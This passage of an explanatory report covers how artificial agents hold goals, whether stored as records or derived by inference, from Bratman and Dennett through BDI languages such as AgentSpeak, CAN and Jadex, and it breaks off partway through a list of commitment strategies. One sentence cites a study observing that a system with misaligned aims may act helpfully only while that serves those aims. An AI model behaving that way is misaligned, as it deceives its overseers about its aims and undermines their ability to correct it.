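# How artificial agents represent goals: stored goals and goals derived by inference

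## What a goal is, and what it means to store one or derive one

An artificial agent is a computer program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Most agents act to bring about some outcome, such as a parcel at a door, a won game or a room at 20 degrees, and that outcome is the agent's goal. Engineers give agents goals in very different ways. The simplest is to store the goal in a record that the agent's decision process reads, so that changing the record changes the goal. An agent can also derive a goal while it runs, from its beliefs about the world and a more basic preference. Many designs do some of both. Others, such as systems that learn to maximise a numerical reward, have no obvious place for a goal, and it can be hard to tell whether a trained neural network has one.

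An operator who wants an agent to drop a stored goal can delete the record. If the agent derived the goal, deleting it may achieve little, because the agent can derive it again from the same premises. The operator has to find the premise responsible and change it. A false belief can also lead an agent to derive a goal that nobody wanted. But an agent that can only read out stored goals cannot form a new one when something happens that its designers did not foresee.

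A hospital robot, for example, should bring a blood sample to the laboratory by 17:00, and it normally uses the lift. Its battery is limited, so it cannot try every route. Along the way it receives messages that deserve different levels of trust, such as a fault report from the lift's controller or a visitor's passing remark that the lift looked broken.

### Belief, desire, goal and intention

A *belief* is something an agent takes to be true of the world, fully or to a degree. The robot believes that the lift works, but may believe it less firmly after the visitor's remark. A *desire* is a state of affairs that the agent is motivated towards, whether or not it acts on that motivation. Desires can conflict, as when the robot desires both a prompt delivery and a full battery. A *goal* is a desired outcome that the agent has adopted to pursue. An *intention* is a goal or plan that the agent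 has committed to, and this commitment limits what else it considers. Applied to a robot, these words describe the roles that certain states play in producing its behaviour, and do not imply that it has experiences.

In standard decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which depends only on its beliefs and desires, so it is not obvious why it would also need intentions. The usual argument for adding them comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who brought it into computer science with two AI researchers in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988). The paper starts from the fact that calculation takes time. Only an agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best action afresh at every instant. The longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the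 deliberation.

Settled plans save some of that work. Someone who has planned to attend a meeting does not keep reconsidering her whole situation. She thinks about how to get there on time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and makes her other arrangements on the assumption that she will be there. The machine that Bratman and colleagues sketch similarly uses a quick filter to discard options that clash with existing plans before it begins the slower process of weighing alternatives. If the robot intends to be at the laboratory by 17:00 and a request arrives to collect linen from another building, the filter can drop the request without any deliberation. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets certain events through even though they clash with the plan. It is difficult to set well, because a plan saves no work if every small surprise reopens it, but a robot that never reopens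 its plan will keep waiting at a broken lift.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman held that even a predominant desire cannot do the job of an intention, because it need not involve any commitment to act. An agent can want one thing most, keep reconsidering, and never look for the means to it, without anything having gone wrong. In Alonso's (2017) summary of Bratman's view, intentions control conduct, while desires are only "potential influencers" of it. An agent with an intention also has new problems to solve. Once the robot intends to deliver the sample, it has to choose a route and a departure time, though it can postpone both choices until they matter.

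An agent can also have a goal that is not an intention. Suppose a player shoots at two targets in a game that ends as soon as she hits either. She knows she cannot hit both, yet it makes sense to try for each. Bratman holds that rational intentions must be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, so he says that she intends only the two attempts, and that hitting each target is a goal but not an intention. The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that this introduces extra intention-like states. One alternative is to say that she intends to hit each target and that the consistency requirement has exceptions.

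The argument for giving an agent intentions is that deliberation takes a lot of computation. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, accepts that where computing power is effectively unlimited for the task, an agent might as well always weigh every option from scratch. But he doubts that this holds for open-ended planning, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation or how to finish a half-written script. For engineering purposes, he also sets aside the philosophical question of whether intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Even if they are, a designer can have good reason to give them a separate place in the program.

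### Three questions about any goal

When people ask whether a machine "has" a certain goal, they may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the goal has its own representation in the system, which could be altered separately. The second is whether someone gave the system the goal or the system worked it out. The third is whether the goal is in the system at all, or whether an observer has attributed it to the system because doing so helps predict its behaviour.

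The standard account of attribution is Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*. Dennett imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. One could trace the physical effects through the machine until a move comes out (the physical stance) or follow the program's instructions (the design stance), but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for either method to be practical. The remaining method, the intentional stance, is to work out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the machine has, and to expect that move. The prediction is the same whether one speaks of the computer's desires or of its "goal-specifications", and Dennett is explicit that his definition does not require the machine *really* to have beliefs and desires.

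This method can leave an agent's goals uncertain, because the observer has to ascribe beliefs and desires together. If the hospital robot stops in front of the lift, it may believe the lift is coming, or it may believe the lift is broken and have a goal of saving its battery. More observations help, but after a wrong prediction the observer can always revise either the beliefs or the goals. Dennett limits this choice by assuming that the agent is well designed, which can be false.

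*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) defends attributing beliefs and goals even to a thermostat, partly as a provocation. The thermostat turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature and on one degree below it. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and a single goal, that the room should be OK. He says one could equally ascribe to it a belief about what the temperature *should* be and another about what it is, and he is not sure which description is better. The same dial setting can therefore count as part of a goal or as the content of a belief, depending on which description one chooses.

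Some philosophers set a stricter standard for saying that something has wants. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. The description "it is looking for food" groups behaviours that probably have no common mechanism, so it adds something that a physiologist's account would miss. A thermostat does badly by this standard because a single switching mechanism explains everything it does.

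Still, the thermostat helps separate the questions. Its set point is represented separately, because a householder can change it with the dial without altering the rest of the device. The householder supplied the set point, and it is inside the device. A cheaper model could have its switching temperature fixed by the shape of a metal strip. It would behave just like the first thermostat set to that temperature, and an observer would attribute the same goal to it, but it would have no separate setting to change.

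*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes how Soar, a long-running program architecture for general problem solving, posts a new subgoal whenever it reaches an impasse. No user supplies this subgoal, but once Soar has posted it, later steps can work on it like any other goal. In Aha's own design, goal-driven autonomy, newly formulated goals similarly go into a set of pending goals. "Derived" therefore describes where a goal came from and "stored" describes how the agent now holds it, so a single goal can be both. An agent that saves a derived goal may keep it after the premises behind it no longer hold. If the robot concludes from a false report that it must find a porter, and saves that conclusion, it may go on looking for a porter after the lift's controller has corrected the report.

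Chess again provides the best example of a goal that has no representation at all. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant anything like "get the queen out early." Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, examined several mechanisms that could produce the habit.

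- The program might contain a rule for building the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances usually arise early, it regularly constructs the goal "deploy the queen" while it runs, although no programmer wrote that goal down.
- The program might consider its pieces in ascending order of value and score each move partly for aggressiveness, with a scoring routine built for the later stages of the game. Few opening moves score well, so it soon runs out of acceptable moves for the lesser pieces and turns to the queen.
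- Its tactics for controlling the centre might be poor. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins remarks that early deployment is then really the *opponent's* goal.
- It might simply execute an instruction to bring the queen out early, without representing that instruction to itself as something it could reason from or test against evidence. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it and does not need to know any rule about stretching.

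An opponent could see much the same early queen moves in all four cases, and someone taking the intentional stance could predict them about equally well, but each case would need a quite different repair. In the scoring case, numbers inside the program cause the moves, but none of them represents early deployment as an outcome to bring about. Something can therefore be inside the system without being represented as a goal. A written record is not enough by itself either. Dennett points out that a man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read does not possess its information in any useful sense. Similarly, the words "deliver by 17:00" in a log file are not one of the robot's goals if its decision process never reads them.

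*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if it is useful, perhaps even indispensable, to ascribe agency to a system, that is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that researchers measure how well a formal model fits the system. The chess cases do not settle that dispute, but they show that even if successful prediction establishes that a system is an agent, it does not establish which of Cummins's mechanisms is at work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a further difficulty with inferring goals from the behaviour of capable systems, which is that a system with misaligned aims may behave helpfully for as long as that serves those aims.

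### Looking a goal up and working one out

Designers can postpone some of these questions while goals stay fixed and obvious. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno (2026) make this point about a proposal by Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, to describe agents at a "knowledge level", where goals explain behaviour and the underlying mechanism is treated separately. This works for chess, but they argue that it stops working in open-ended settings where an agent has to keep resetting its goals, because the designer needs to know how the resetting happens.

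Aha gives the clearest statement of when an agent has to reason about its goals at all. Let *S* be the set of situations the agent can encounter and *G* the set of goals it could pursue. Suppose the designer supplies a complete function

$$F_g : S \rightarrow G$$

which assigns a goal to every situation in *S*. Choosing a goal is then only retrieval. The agent identifies its situation and reads off the answer. Inference becomes necessary when nobody can feasibly supply such a function, and Aha regards that as normal in rich environments.

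Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts matter to the robot's choice of goal, such as whether the lift works, whether the battery will last for the long route, and whether a porter is free. A table with a separate row for every combination would need 2²⁰ rows, or just over a million, and more if it also had to account for how reliable each message is. A complete function can also be a compact rule, like the thermostat's two-line rule, which covers every temperature. A designer can write such a rule when they can foresee which facts matter and how they combine, but that is hard to do for the robot on a bad afternoon.

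In one sense every deterministic agent has a function from situations to goals, because one could run it in each situation (counting its memory as part of the situation) and write down the resulting goal. Lookup and inference differ in what the designer supplies. For lookup the designer supplies the goals themselves, whereas for inference the designer supplies premises and a way of reasoning from them, so the agent may reach a goal that the designer never considered.

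Cummins gives an everyday example of the same contrast. An expert system for repairing appliances might contain the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to work out from this that she should check the plug. She is slower than the system and makes different mistakes, but her belief is more flexible than the system's rule. If she wanted to stop a child from starting the machine, the same belief would lead her to unplug it.

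But that flexibility means the belief does not determine what to do until the novice adds a goal. Cummins gives her one at the outset, which is to start the appliance. Likewise, the robot goes from "the lift is broken" to "find another route" only because it already has to reach the laboratory. In a formal model by Michael Cox that Aha describes, the function that produces a new goal, β(*s*, *g*) → *g*′, takes the current goal *g* as an input alongside the situation *s*.

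The robot may have derived its delivery goal too, from a desire that patients get their results on time and a belief about what is in the tube. That desire then needs a source. If deriving a goal always requires a motivational premise, the chain must start from a stored motivation that the agent did not derive. But McCarthy's alternative description of the thermostat, in which it has a belief about what the temperature should be, raises the possibility that an agent could derive a goal from the right sort of belief alone.

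## Goals as stored records in belief–desire–intention programs

Since the 1980s, programmers have built agents around Bratman's vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions. One of the first was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. In 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak, a compact programming language in the same style, and the Jason platform runs an extended version of it. In these belief–desire–intention (BDI) programs, a person can find the line of source code that contains the goal. But the running agent often stores less about the goal than the code suggests, and several later languages try to store goals as proper records.

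### One cycle of the interpreter

An AgentSpeak programmer writes a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a context (what the agent must believe for the plan to be suitable) and a body (the steps to carry out). Two plans for the hospital robot might look like this:

```
+sample(S) : tray(empty)   <- load(S); !at(lab); hand_over(S).
+!at(lab)  : lift(working) <- go_to(lift); ride_to(floor3); go_to(lab_door).
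```

The trigger comes before the colon, the context between the colon and the arrow, and the body after the arrow. A plus sign marks something new, so `+sample(S)` means the robot has just come to believe there is a sample, and S stands for whichever sample it is. An exclamation mark signals a goal. The first plan contains the goal `!at(lab)`, and the second plan is a way of dealing with it.

*BDI Agent Architectures*, by De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes a generic interpreter that, for as long as the agent runs, repeatedly collects new events, updates the agent's beliefs, selects plans, and executes one step of an intention. With the robot's two plans, the interpreter works as follows.

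1. A nurse puts sample s17 on the counter, and the robot's scanner reads the label. The interpreter adds `sample(s17)` to the beliefs and posts the event `+sample(s17)`.
2. It searches the library for plans whose trigger matches this event. The first plan matches, and its context holds because the robot believes that its tray is empty. If several plans passed both tests, the interpreter would have to choose one. In many languages that choice is arbitrary or follows the order of the plans in the file.
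3. The event came from outside, so the interpreter starts a new intention, which is a stack of plans, and puts the first plan on it. The robot loads the sample.
4. The next step, `!at(lab)`, is not a physical action. Executing it posts a new event, `+!at(lab)`, which matches the second plan. The robot believes that the lift works, so the interpreter places the second plan on top of the first in the same stack.
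5. The robot goes to the lift, rides to the third floor and drives to the laboratory door, at one step per cycle. The second plan then has no steps left. The interpreter takes it off the stack and returns to the first plan, and the robot hands over the sample.

If the lift breaks down while the robot is on its way there, the interpreter has already checked the second plan's context, so the robot detects the failure only when `ride_to(floor3)` fails. Jason then posts a failure event, and the programmer can write a plan that responds to it. Other languages automatically search for another plan with the same trigger, such as one that takes the long route if the battery is full. If they find none, they search for alternative plans for the goal above.

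In this example, the goal of being at the laboratory appears as text in the first plan and, while the robot pursues it, also as an entry on the intention stack. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, explain how limited that entry is in PRS and AgentSpeak. A goal normally comes into existence when a plan calls it, and it disappears when the agent has no more plans to try for it. PRS has no way to suspend a goal, or to end one from outside the plan that called it. An operator who wants the robot to keep the sample but stop heading for the laboratory therefore has no separate goal record to delete. Some later platforms offer a way around this. Jason, for example, has functions that access the interpreter's internal data and can abort a goal.

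### Goals to do and goals to be

In AgentSpeak, the goal `!at(lab)` works like a subroutine call, although it looks like a description of a state. The interpreter uses it to find a matching plan and never compares it with the agent's beliefs. The survey by de Silva and colleagues calls such goals *procedural*, or "goals to do". A *declarative* goal, or goal "to be", describes a state that the agent can check against its beliefs.

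Procedural and declarative goals lead to different behaviour when a plan finishes without producing the state the programmer intended. Suppose someone on the second floor calls the lift while the robot is inside. The doors open, the step `ride_to(floor3)` reports success, and the robot drives to the spot where the laboratory would be on the third floor. Every step has succeeded, so the interpreter removes the plan from the stack, and the robot hands over a blood sample at a linen store. This happens even if the robot has read a sign showing which floor it is on, because nothing in the procedural goal refers to that belief. With a declarative goal, the interpreter would check whether the robot believes `at(lab)`, find that it does not, and keep the goal open.

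A declarative goal can also end early. If a porter pushes the robot to the laboratory, the goal succeeds at once, while the procedural version might send the robot back down to catch the lift. But the agent checks the goal only against its own beliefs, so if the robot believes it is on the third floor when it is on the second, it will wrongly close a declarative goal too.

A programmer can get some of this in a procedural language by ending the plan with `?at(lab)`, a test that fails unless the robot believes that it has arrived. The language CAN, which Michael Winikoff and colleagues introduced in 2002, builds the idea into the goal itself. A goal in CAN has the form

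$$\mathrm{Goal}(\varphi_s,\ P,\ \varphi_f)$$

where $\varphi_s$ describes the wanted state, $P$ is a program for reaching it, and $\varphi_f$ is a condition under which the agent should give up. For the robot, $\varphi_s$ could be "I am at the laboratory", $P$ could be the plans for getting there, and $\varphi_f$ could be "the laboratory has closed". The goal succeeds if the agent believes $\varphi_s$ and fails if it believes $\varphi_f$. If $P$ ends or gets stuck while the agent believes neither, the agent starts $P$ again.

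### The shop with no soda

An agent can go too far in retrying a failed goal, as Sardina and Padgham show with an example in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*. An agent wants to quench her thirst, so she adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. When she reaches the shop, the soda has sold out, but there are bottles of water, which would also quench her thirst.

An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole goal of quenching her thirst, because the language lets an agent discard an intention as soon as it cannot take the next step. A CAN agent may instead wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. Her subgoal is declarative, so she keeps restarting it until she has soda or a failure condition comes true. CAN never treats the subgoal as stuck, so she never considers another way to quench her thirst. The programmer could prevent this by making "the shop has no soda" a failure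 condition, but only if they had thought of that possibility in advance.

Sardina and Padgham's own language, CANPLAN2, changes two rules. An agent restarts a goal only if restarting gives her something different to try; otherwise the goal counts as stuck. She also abandons her current approach to a goal only if there is another she can act on immediately. In the shop, restarting "buy soda" offers nothing new, so that subgoal gets stuck, and so does the soda plan for quenching her thirst. The interpreter then looks for another plan to quench her thirst and finds the one for buying water. If the shop had no water either, she would keep her goal and wait.

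CANPLAN2 checks every active goal at the end of each cycle, whereas an agent in the older versions could keep pursuing a goal it had already achieved. Sardina and Padgham prove that a CANPLAN2 agent drops a declarative goal only if it believes the goal has succeeded or failed, or if the goal was a means to some higher goal that has ended or that the agent can now pursue in another way. This result gives an operator a complete list of possible explanations for a missing goal.

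The agent switches to water because a programmer has already written a water plan with the same trigger as the soda plan, and the new rules ensure that the interpreter looks for it. The agent does not work out that water quenches thirst. The repair also relies on a plan having a good chance of working when its context holds. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that the agent may still persist for too long if there is always some plan to execute but none ever achieves the goal. This could happen to a robot that can always press the lift button again.

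### Four types of goal and their life cycle

Every goal in CAN is a state that the agent should reach once, but many everyday goals don't fit this form. Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues (2005) describe four types of goal in *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems* and implement them in Jadex, a Java-based platform. Their test case is a robot that cleans a museum by day and guards it at night.

| Type | What the goal specifies | Success | Failure |
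|---|---|---|---|
| Perform | An activity, such as greeting a visitor | At least one plan has run | No plan applies |
| Achieve | A state to bring about, such as a piece of litter being in a bin | The agent believes that the state holds | A failure condition comes true, or the agent runs out of plans and none has completed successfully |
| Query | Information to obtain, such as the location of a bin | The agent has an answer | As for an achieve goal |
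| Maintain | A state to preserve, such as a charged battery | No final success; the goal is idle while the state holds | No final failure; the goal becomes "unmaintainable" if no plan is left, and the agent may try again later |

If a maintain goal requires at least 20% charge, the robot goes to the charger when it falls below 20%, leaves as soon as it is back at 20%, and soon has to return. Braubach and colleagues therefore let the programmer add a second condition, such as 100% charge, which the robot must reach before the goal becomes idle again. A perform goal can have a "redo" setting, so that the robot starts a new patrol each time it finishes one. An achieve goal can also end as "unknown" if its plans ran properly but the agent cannot tell whether they produced the wanted state. This would happen if the hospital robot put the sample through a hatch and could not see whether anyone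 had picked it up.

De Silva and colleagues class Jadex among the languages with procedural goals. That label fits its perform goals, but its achieve goals can have a target condition that the agent checks against its beliefs. Elsewhere, they treat such a condition as the defining feature of a declarative goal.

According to the platform's own guide, Jadex stores each adopted goal as an object with its own attributes, in a "goalbase" separate from the beliefs and plans. An adopted goal can be in one of three states. The agent is currently pursuing an *active* goal but not an *option*. It cannot activate a *suspended* goal for now because the goal's context condition, which the programmer attached to it, does not hold. In this report's terms, an option is closer to a desire than to a goal.

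The context condition of the museum robot's patrol goal is that it is night and the robot is not charging. At dawn, Jadex suspends the goal and ends any running patrol plan. When night returns, the goal becomes an option, and a separate deliberation mechanism decides whether to make it active. The goal remains stored throughout, but the plan's progress is lost. The robot's plan for clearing up litter therefore begins by checking whether the robot is already carrying some, in case an earlier attempt was interrupted partway through.

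A goal can also have a creation condition, which brings it into existence, and a drop condition, which removes it. In the museum example, the robot creates a clean-up goal when it knows of some litter and is not already cleaning. It drops the goal if the litter has gone or if it detects a closer piece. The programmers added the "not already cleaning" requirement to prevent multiple clean-up goals from existing at once, because the 2005 implementation had no mechanism for choosing among them.

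An agent with separate goal records can also have a goal that it has no plan for. Braubach and Pokahr later extended the life cycle so that such a goal can stay active. One of their examples is wanting one's football team to win. Similarly, the hospital robot could have the goal that the lift be repaired. It could not repair the lift itself, but while the goal was active, it could refuse other goals that would get in the technician's way. PRS could not represent such a goal, because its goals exist only while the agent has plans for them.

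### Where the goals come from

These designs make goals easy to inspect. In Jadex, an engineer can look up each goal, its target and its current state, and can change the conditions in the file that defines the agent. Even in AgentSpeak, the intention stack shows that the robot is riding the lift to get to the laboratory, and that it is going there because it noticed sample s17. The stack doesn't explain why the robot delivers samples at all. It does so because someone wrote a plan that is triggered by a new sample.

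CANPLAN2 seems to go further, because it has a library of rules that let an agent adopt goals on the basis of its beliefs. Sardina and Padgham give this one for a cleaning robot:

$$\textit{RoomDirty} \wedge \neg\textit{Busy} \;\rightsquigarrow\; \mathrm{Goal}(\neg\textit{RoomDirty},\ !\textit{clean},\ \textit{HasWork})$$

If the robot believes that the room is dirty and that it is not busy, it may adopt the goal of a clean room, and it drops the goal if other work arrives. The beliefs trigger the goal, but the preference for clean rooms is in the rule. Such rules are a compact form of Aha's function from situations to goals. Rules with variables can produce goals about rooms or samples the programmer didn't know about, but each of these goals is a template with the blanks filled in.

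Like other derived goals, these goals return if an operator deletes them from a running agent. CANPLAN2 adopts a deleted goal again by the end of the next cycle unless the operator also changes the rule or one of the triggering beliefs.

De Silva and colleagues note that most BDI languages also provide no way for an agent to deliberate about whether to adopt a goal. CANPLAN2 requires the agent to have some relevant plan for the goal, but does not check whether the goal conflicts with others the agent is already pursuing. Sardina and Padgham list this as a limitation and sketch an extra rule that would reject conflicting goals. Other languages have stricter tests of whether a goal fits the agent's beliefs. Jason and a similar platform, JACK, can alternate between intentions, executing one step of each in turn. A robot with one intention to go to the laboratory and another to go to the charger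 could then take a step towards the lift, take a step back towards the charger, and make no progress on either.

The theory behind these languages includes a separate stage for producing candidate goals. Omicini's *AgentSpeak(L) & Jason* describes the control loop that Rao and Georgeff proposed in 1995, in which each pass starts with an "option generator" and a separate step then selects among the options. In the usual textbook account, the generator derives desires from the agent's updated beliefs and current intentions. The AgentSpeak cycle keeps little of this stage beyond matching events to plans.

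A trained model could in principle generate options from an agent's beliefs and intentions, but there is little sign that researchers have tried this as a separate component. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviews 98 papers that add machine learning to BDI agents or to agents with a similar structure. Of these, 81 dealt with representing beliefs, with planning, or with both, and none dealt with option generation. Few dealt with desires at all. The survey gives the number of papers on representing desires as six in its text and fifteen in its table. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid option generation because it has to be reliable, and a language model might produce irrelevant or impossible options.

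Such work may exist even though the survey counted none, because the survey covered only the first five pages of results for each query on each search engine, plus papers that earlier surveys had covered. It also notes that many recent agents generate options implicitly, within a single trained model. A survey that sorts papers by component would not count those agents under option generation, even if they constantly produce their own goals.

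Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, take a different approach and make the link between beliefs and desires part of the record. An ontology, in this sense, is a formal vocabulary that software can reason with. Two of its axioms are

$$\textit{Belief} \sqsubseteq \exists\,\textit{motivates}.\textit{Desire} \qquad\qquad \textit{Desire} \sqsubseteq \exists\,\textit{isMotivatedBy}.\textit{Belief}$$

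which mean that every belief motivates at least one desire, and that every desire has at least one belief that motivates it. In their example, an agent's banking app announces that someone called Ghadeh has requested $250. This produces the belief that Ghadeh has requested the money, the belief motivates a desire to pay her, and the desire leads to an intention to pay. Each link is in the record together with the process that created it. If the request later turns out to be fraudulent, an engineer can find the desire that depended on it. Jadex's goal objects hold no comparable record of the beliefs behind a goal.

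The first axiom is hard to accept as a claim about agents in general, since the hospital robot may believe that the corridor is green without that belief motivating anything. In practice the axiom does little harm, because when no desire is recorded, a reasoner for this kind of ontology infers that an unrecorded one exists instead of reporting an error.

A bigger problem is that the "motivates" link does not explain why the request should lead to a desire to pay. A suspicious agent could have the same belief and want to block the sender. The ontology allows the process that forms a desire to draw on other mental states, so a designer could include an existing desire to settle debts, but the axioms do not require one and the payment example has none. To run an agent, Zuppiroli and colleagues connect the ontology to SEMAS, a platform whose rules each consist of a triggering belief, further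 conditions and a list of actions. An action can form a new desire, and the programmer decides which desire follows from which belief.

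## Which goals an agent's beliefs rule out

A BDI agent's beliefs can rule out some goals, though they do not by themselves explain why the agent wants anything. A robot that believes the laboratory has closed for the day should stop trying to deliver there today, wherever that goal came from. Around 1990, AI researchers began to write such rules in logic, treating a belief as either held or not held. The rules were meant to filter goals that an agent already has or is considering, although one of them also unintentionally creates goals.

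### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), specify when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*:

$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(p) \equiv \mathrm{BEL}(\neg p) \wedge \mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}\ p) \wedge \mathrm{BEFORE}\big[\mathrm{BEL}(p) \vee \mathrm{BEL}(\Box \neg p),\ \neg \mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}\ p)\big]$$

Here LATER *p* means that *p* is false now but will be true at some later time, and □¬*p* means that *p* will be false from now on. The agent believes that *p* is false and has the goal that *p* become true. Before dropping this goal, the agent must come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

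Suppose the hospital robot learns at 16:45 that the laboratory has closed for the day. If *p* is "sample s17 reaches the laboratory today", the robot now believes that *p* will never be true, and it can drop the goal. If *p* is just "sample s17 reaches the laboratory", the robot has to keep the goal overnight because the laboratory will open again in the morning, even if the blood will be useless by then. The definition also depends on what the robot believes, so a false report of closure would let it drop a goal that it could have achieved.

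Cohen and Levesque call an agent *fanatically* committed if it drops a goal only on these two grounds. They also define a *relativized* commitment, which lets the agent drop the goal if it comes to believe that a further condition, such as "the doctor still wants the result", is false. This is useful for derived goals, because the condition can be the premise from which the agent derived the goal. If the robot stops believing the premise, it can drop the goal too.

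The definition refers to the belief that *p* is true now, not the belief that it will become true. The AI researcher Drew McDermott showed why this matters in an example from 1982. Dudley intends to rescue Nell from an oncoming train. He is confident that he will do what he intends, so he concludes that Nell will be saved. He therefore sees no reason to keep the intention and drops it, and Nell dies. If saving Nell is a persistent goal, Dudley has to keep it, however confident he is, until he believes that she is safe or that she cannot be saved.

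### Three ways to fit goals to beliefs

These logics represent an agent's beliefs by a set of *possible worlds*, which are complete scenarios the agent has not ruled out. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. If the robot does not know whether the laboratory door is locked, the door is locked in some of these worlds and unlocked in others. A second set contains the scenarios the agent has chosen to aim at, and its goals are whatever is true in all of those. A realism constraint specifies how the two sets must be related.

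Cohen and Levesque require every goal world to be a belief world as well. Anything true in all the belief worlds is then true in all the goal worlds:

$$\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \rightarrow \mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi)$$

Under this rule, called *realism*, the robot must drop any goal it believes is impossible. If it believes that *p* will never be true, then "*p* will never be true" becomes one of its goals. That contradicts the goal that *p* be true later, and an agent's goals have to be consistent. Unfortunately, the rule also turns everything else the robot believes into a goal, so a robot that believes the sun will rise tomorrow has the sunrise as a goal.

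To avoid this, Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, proposed *strong realism*. In their logic each world is a tree, whose branches are the courses of action still open to the agent. An outcome is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them. Every belief world must contain a goal world, which is the same tree with some branches possibly cut away. It follows that

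$$\mathrm{GOAL}(\alpha) \rightarrow \mathrm{BEL}(\alpha)$$

where α is a statement about what is optional, such as "there is a way to reach the laboratory". The robot must believe that there is such a way, but it does not have to believe that it will arrive. Nor does the sunrise have to be a goal, because the agent can have additional goal worlds that match none of its belief worlds.

Strong realism is strict about uncertainty. If the robot cannot tell whether the laboratory is locked, then in some of its belief worlds no branch leads inside, so it cannot adopt the goal of delivering the sample. It could only adopt a safer goal, such as trying the door. *Weak realism* drops this requirement and asks only that at least one world belong to both sets:

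$$\mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi) \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\neg\varphi)$$

| Constraint | Goal of delivering when the laboratory is certainly locked | Goal of delivering when it may be locked | Sunrise as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Forbidden | Permitted | Required |
| Strong realism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Optional |
| Weak realism | Forbidden | Permitted | Optional |

Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, suggests that agents with different jobs need different constraints. An air-traffic controller should be cautious, while an agent that trades shares has to take some risks. Fasli describes four systems between realism and weak realism, intended for such "bold" agents. In one of them, an agent intends only what it desires, and does not desire anything it believes to be false or impossible. By the usual criteria, this system's one fault is that the agent cannot intend something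 it does not desire, but this is hardly a fault if an intention is a goal to which the agent has committed itself.

### Intending without expecting to succeed

The criteria come from Bratman's *asymmetry thesis*. Bratman held that it is irrational to intend something that one believes one will not do, but that it can be rational to intend something without believing that one will do it. A logic of intention should therefore include the first of these formulas as a law, but not the second:

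$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\neg\varphi) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \rightarrow \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)$$

Suppose the lift is broken and the robot's battery may not last the long route. The robot can sensibly intend to reach the laboratory while asking a porter to stand by in case it gets stuck. If it had to believe it would succeed before forming an intention, it could never commit to anything doubtful. But it would make no sense for the robot to intend to reach the laboratory if it believed the battery was certain to run out halfway.

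Rao and Georgeff extended the thesis to the other pairings of belief, desire and intention, which gives nine principles in all. According to Fasli, strong realism violates three of them, because the agent has to believe whatever it desires or intends. Realism violates another three, because the agent has to desire and intend whatever it believes. Weak realism satisfies all nine. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) accept that their earlier logic captured only a weak form of the thesis. *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*, by da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, extends the belief–goal part of the thesis to beliefs that come in degrees.

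Some philosophers reject the second half of the thesis. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something just is to believe, on the basis of one's practical reasoning, that one will do it. This view offers a simple explanation of why intentions should be consistent, since two conflicting intentions would be two conflicting beliefs. The robot with the doubtful battery is an awkward case for it. On this view, if the robot does not believe that it will arrive, it intends only to set out or to try. An engineer could work with that description, but the robot would still need a lasting commitment to the delivery, or it would have no reason to call the porter when the battery failed.

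### Three robots on one afternoon

Realism constraints say which goals an agent can have at a given moment. *Commitment strategies* say how long it keeps an intention as its beliefs change. Rao and Georgeff define three of them with a single pattern:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\textit{inevitable}\ \Diamond\varphi) \rightarrow \textit{inevitable}\,\big[\mathrm{INTEND}(\textit{inevitable}\ \Diamond\varphi)\ \mathsf{U}\ X\big]$$

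The symbol ◇φ means that φ is true at some point from now on, and **U** means "until". An agent that intends to bring about φ keeps that intention until *X* is the case, and *X* depends on the strategy:

- for **blind** commitment, *X* is BEL(φ), so the agent stops only when it believes that it has succeeded;
- for **single-minded** commitment, *X* is BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(*optional* ◇φ), so the agent also stops when it no longer believes that success is an option;
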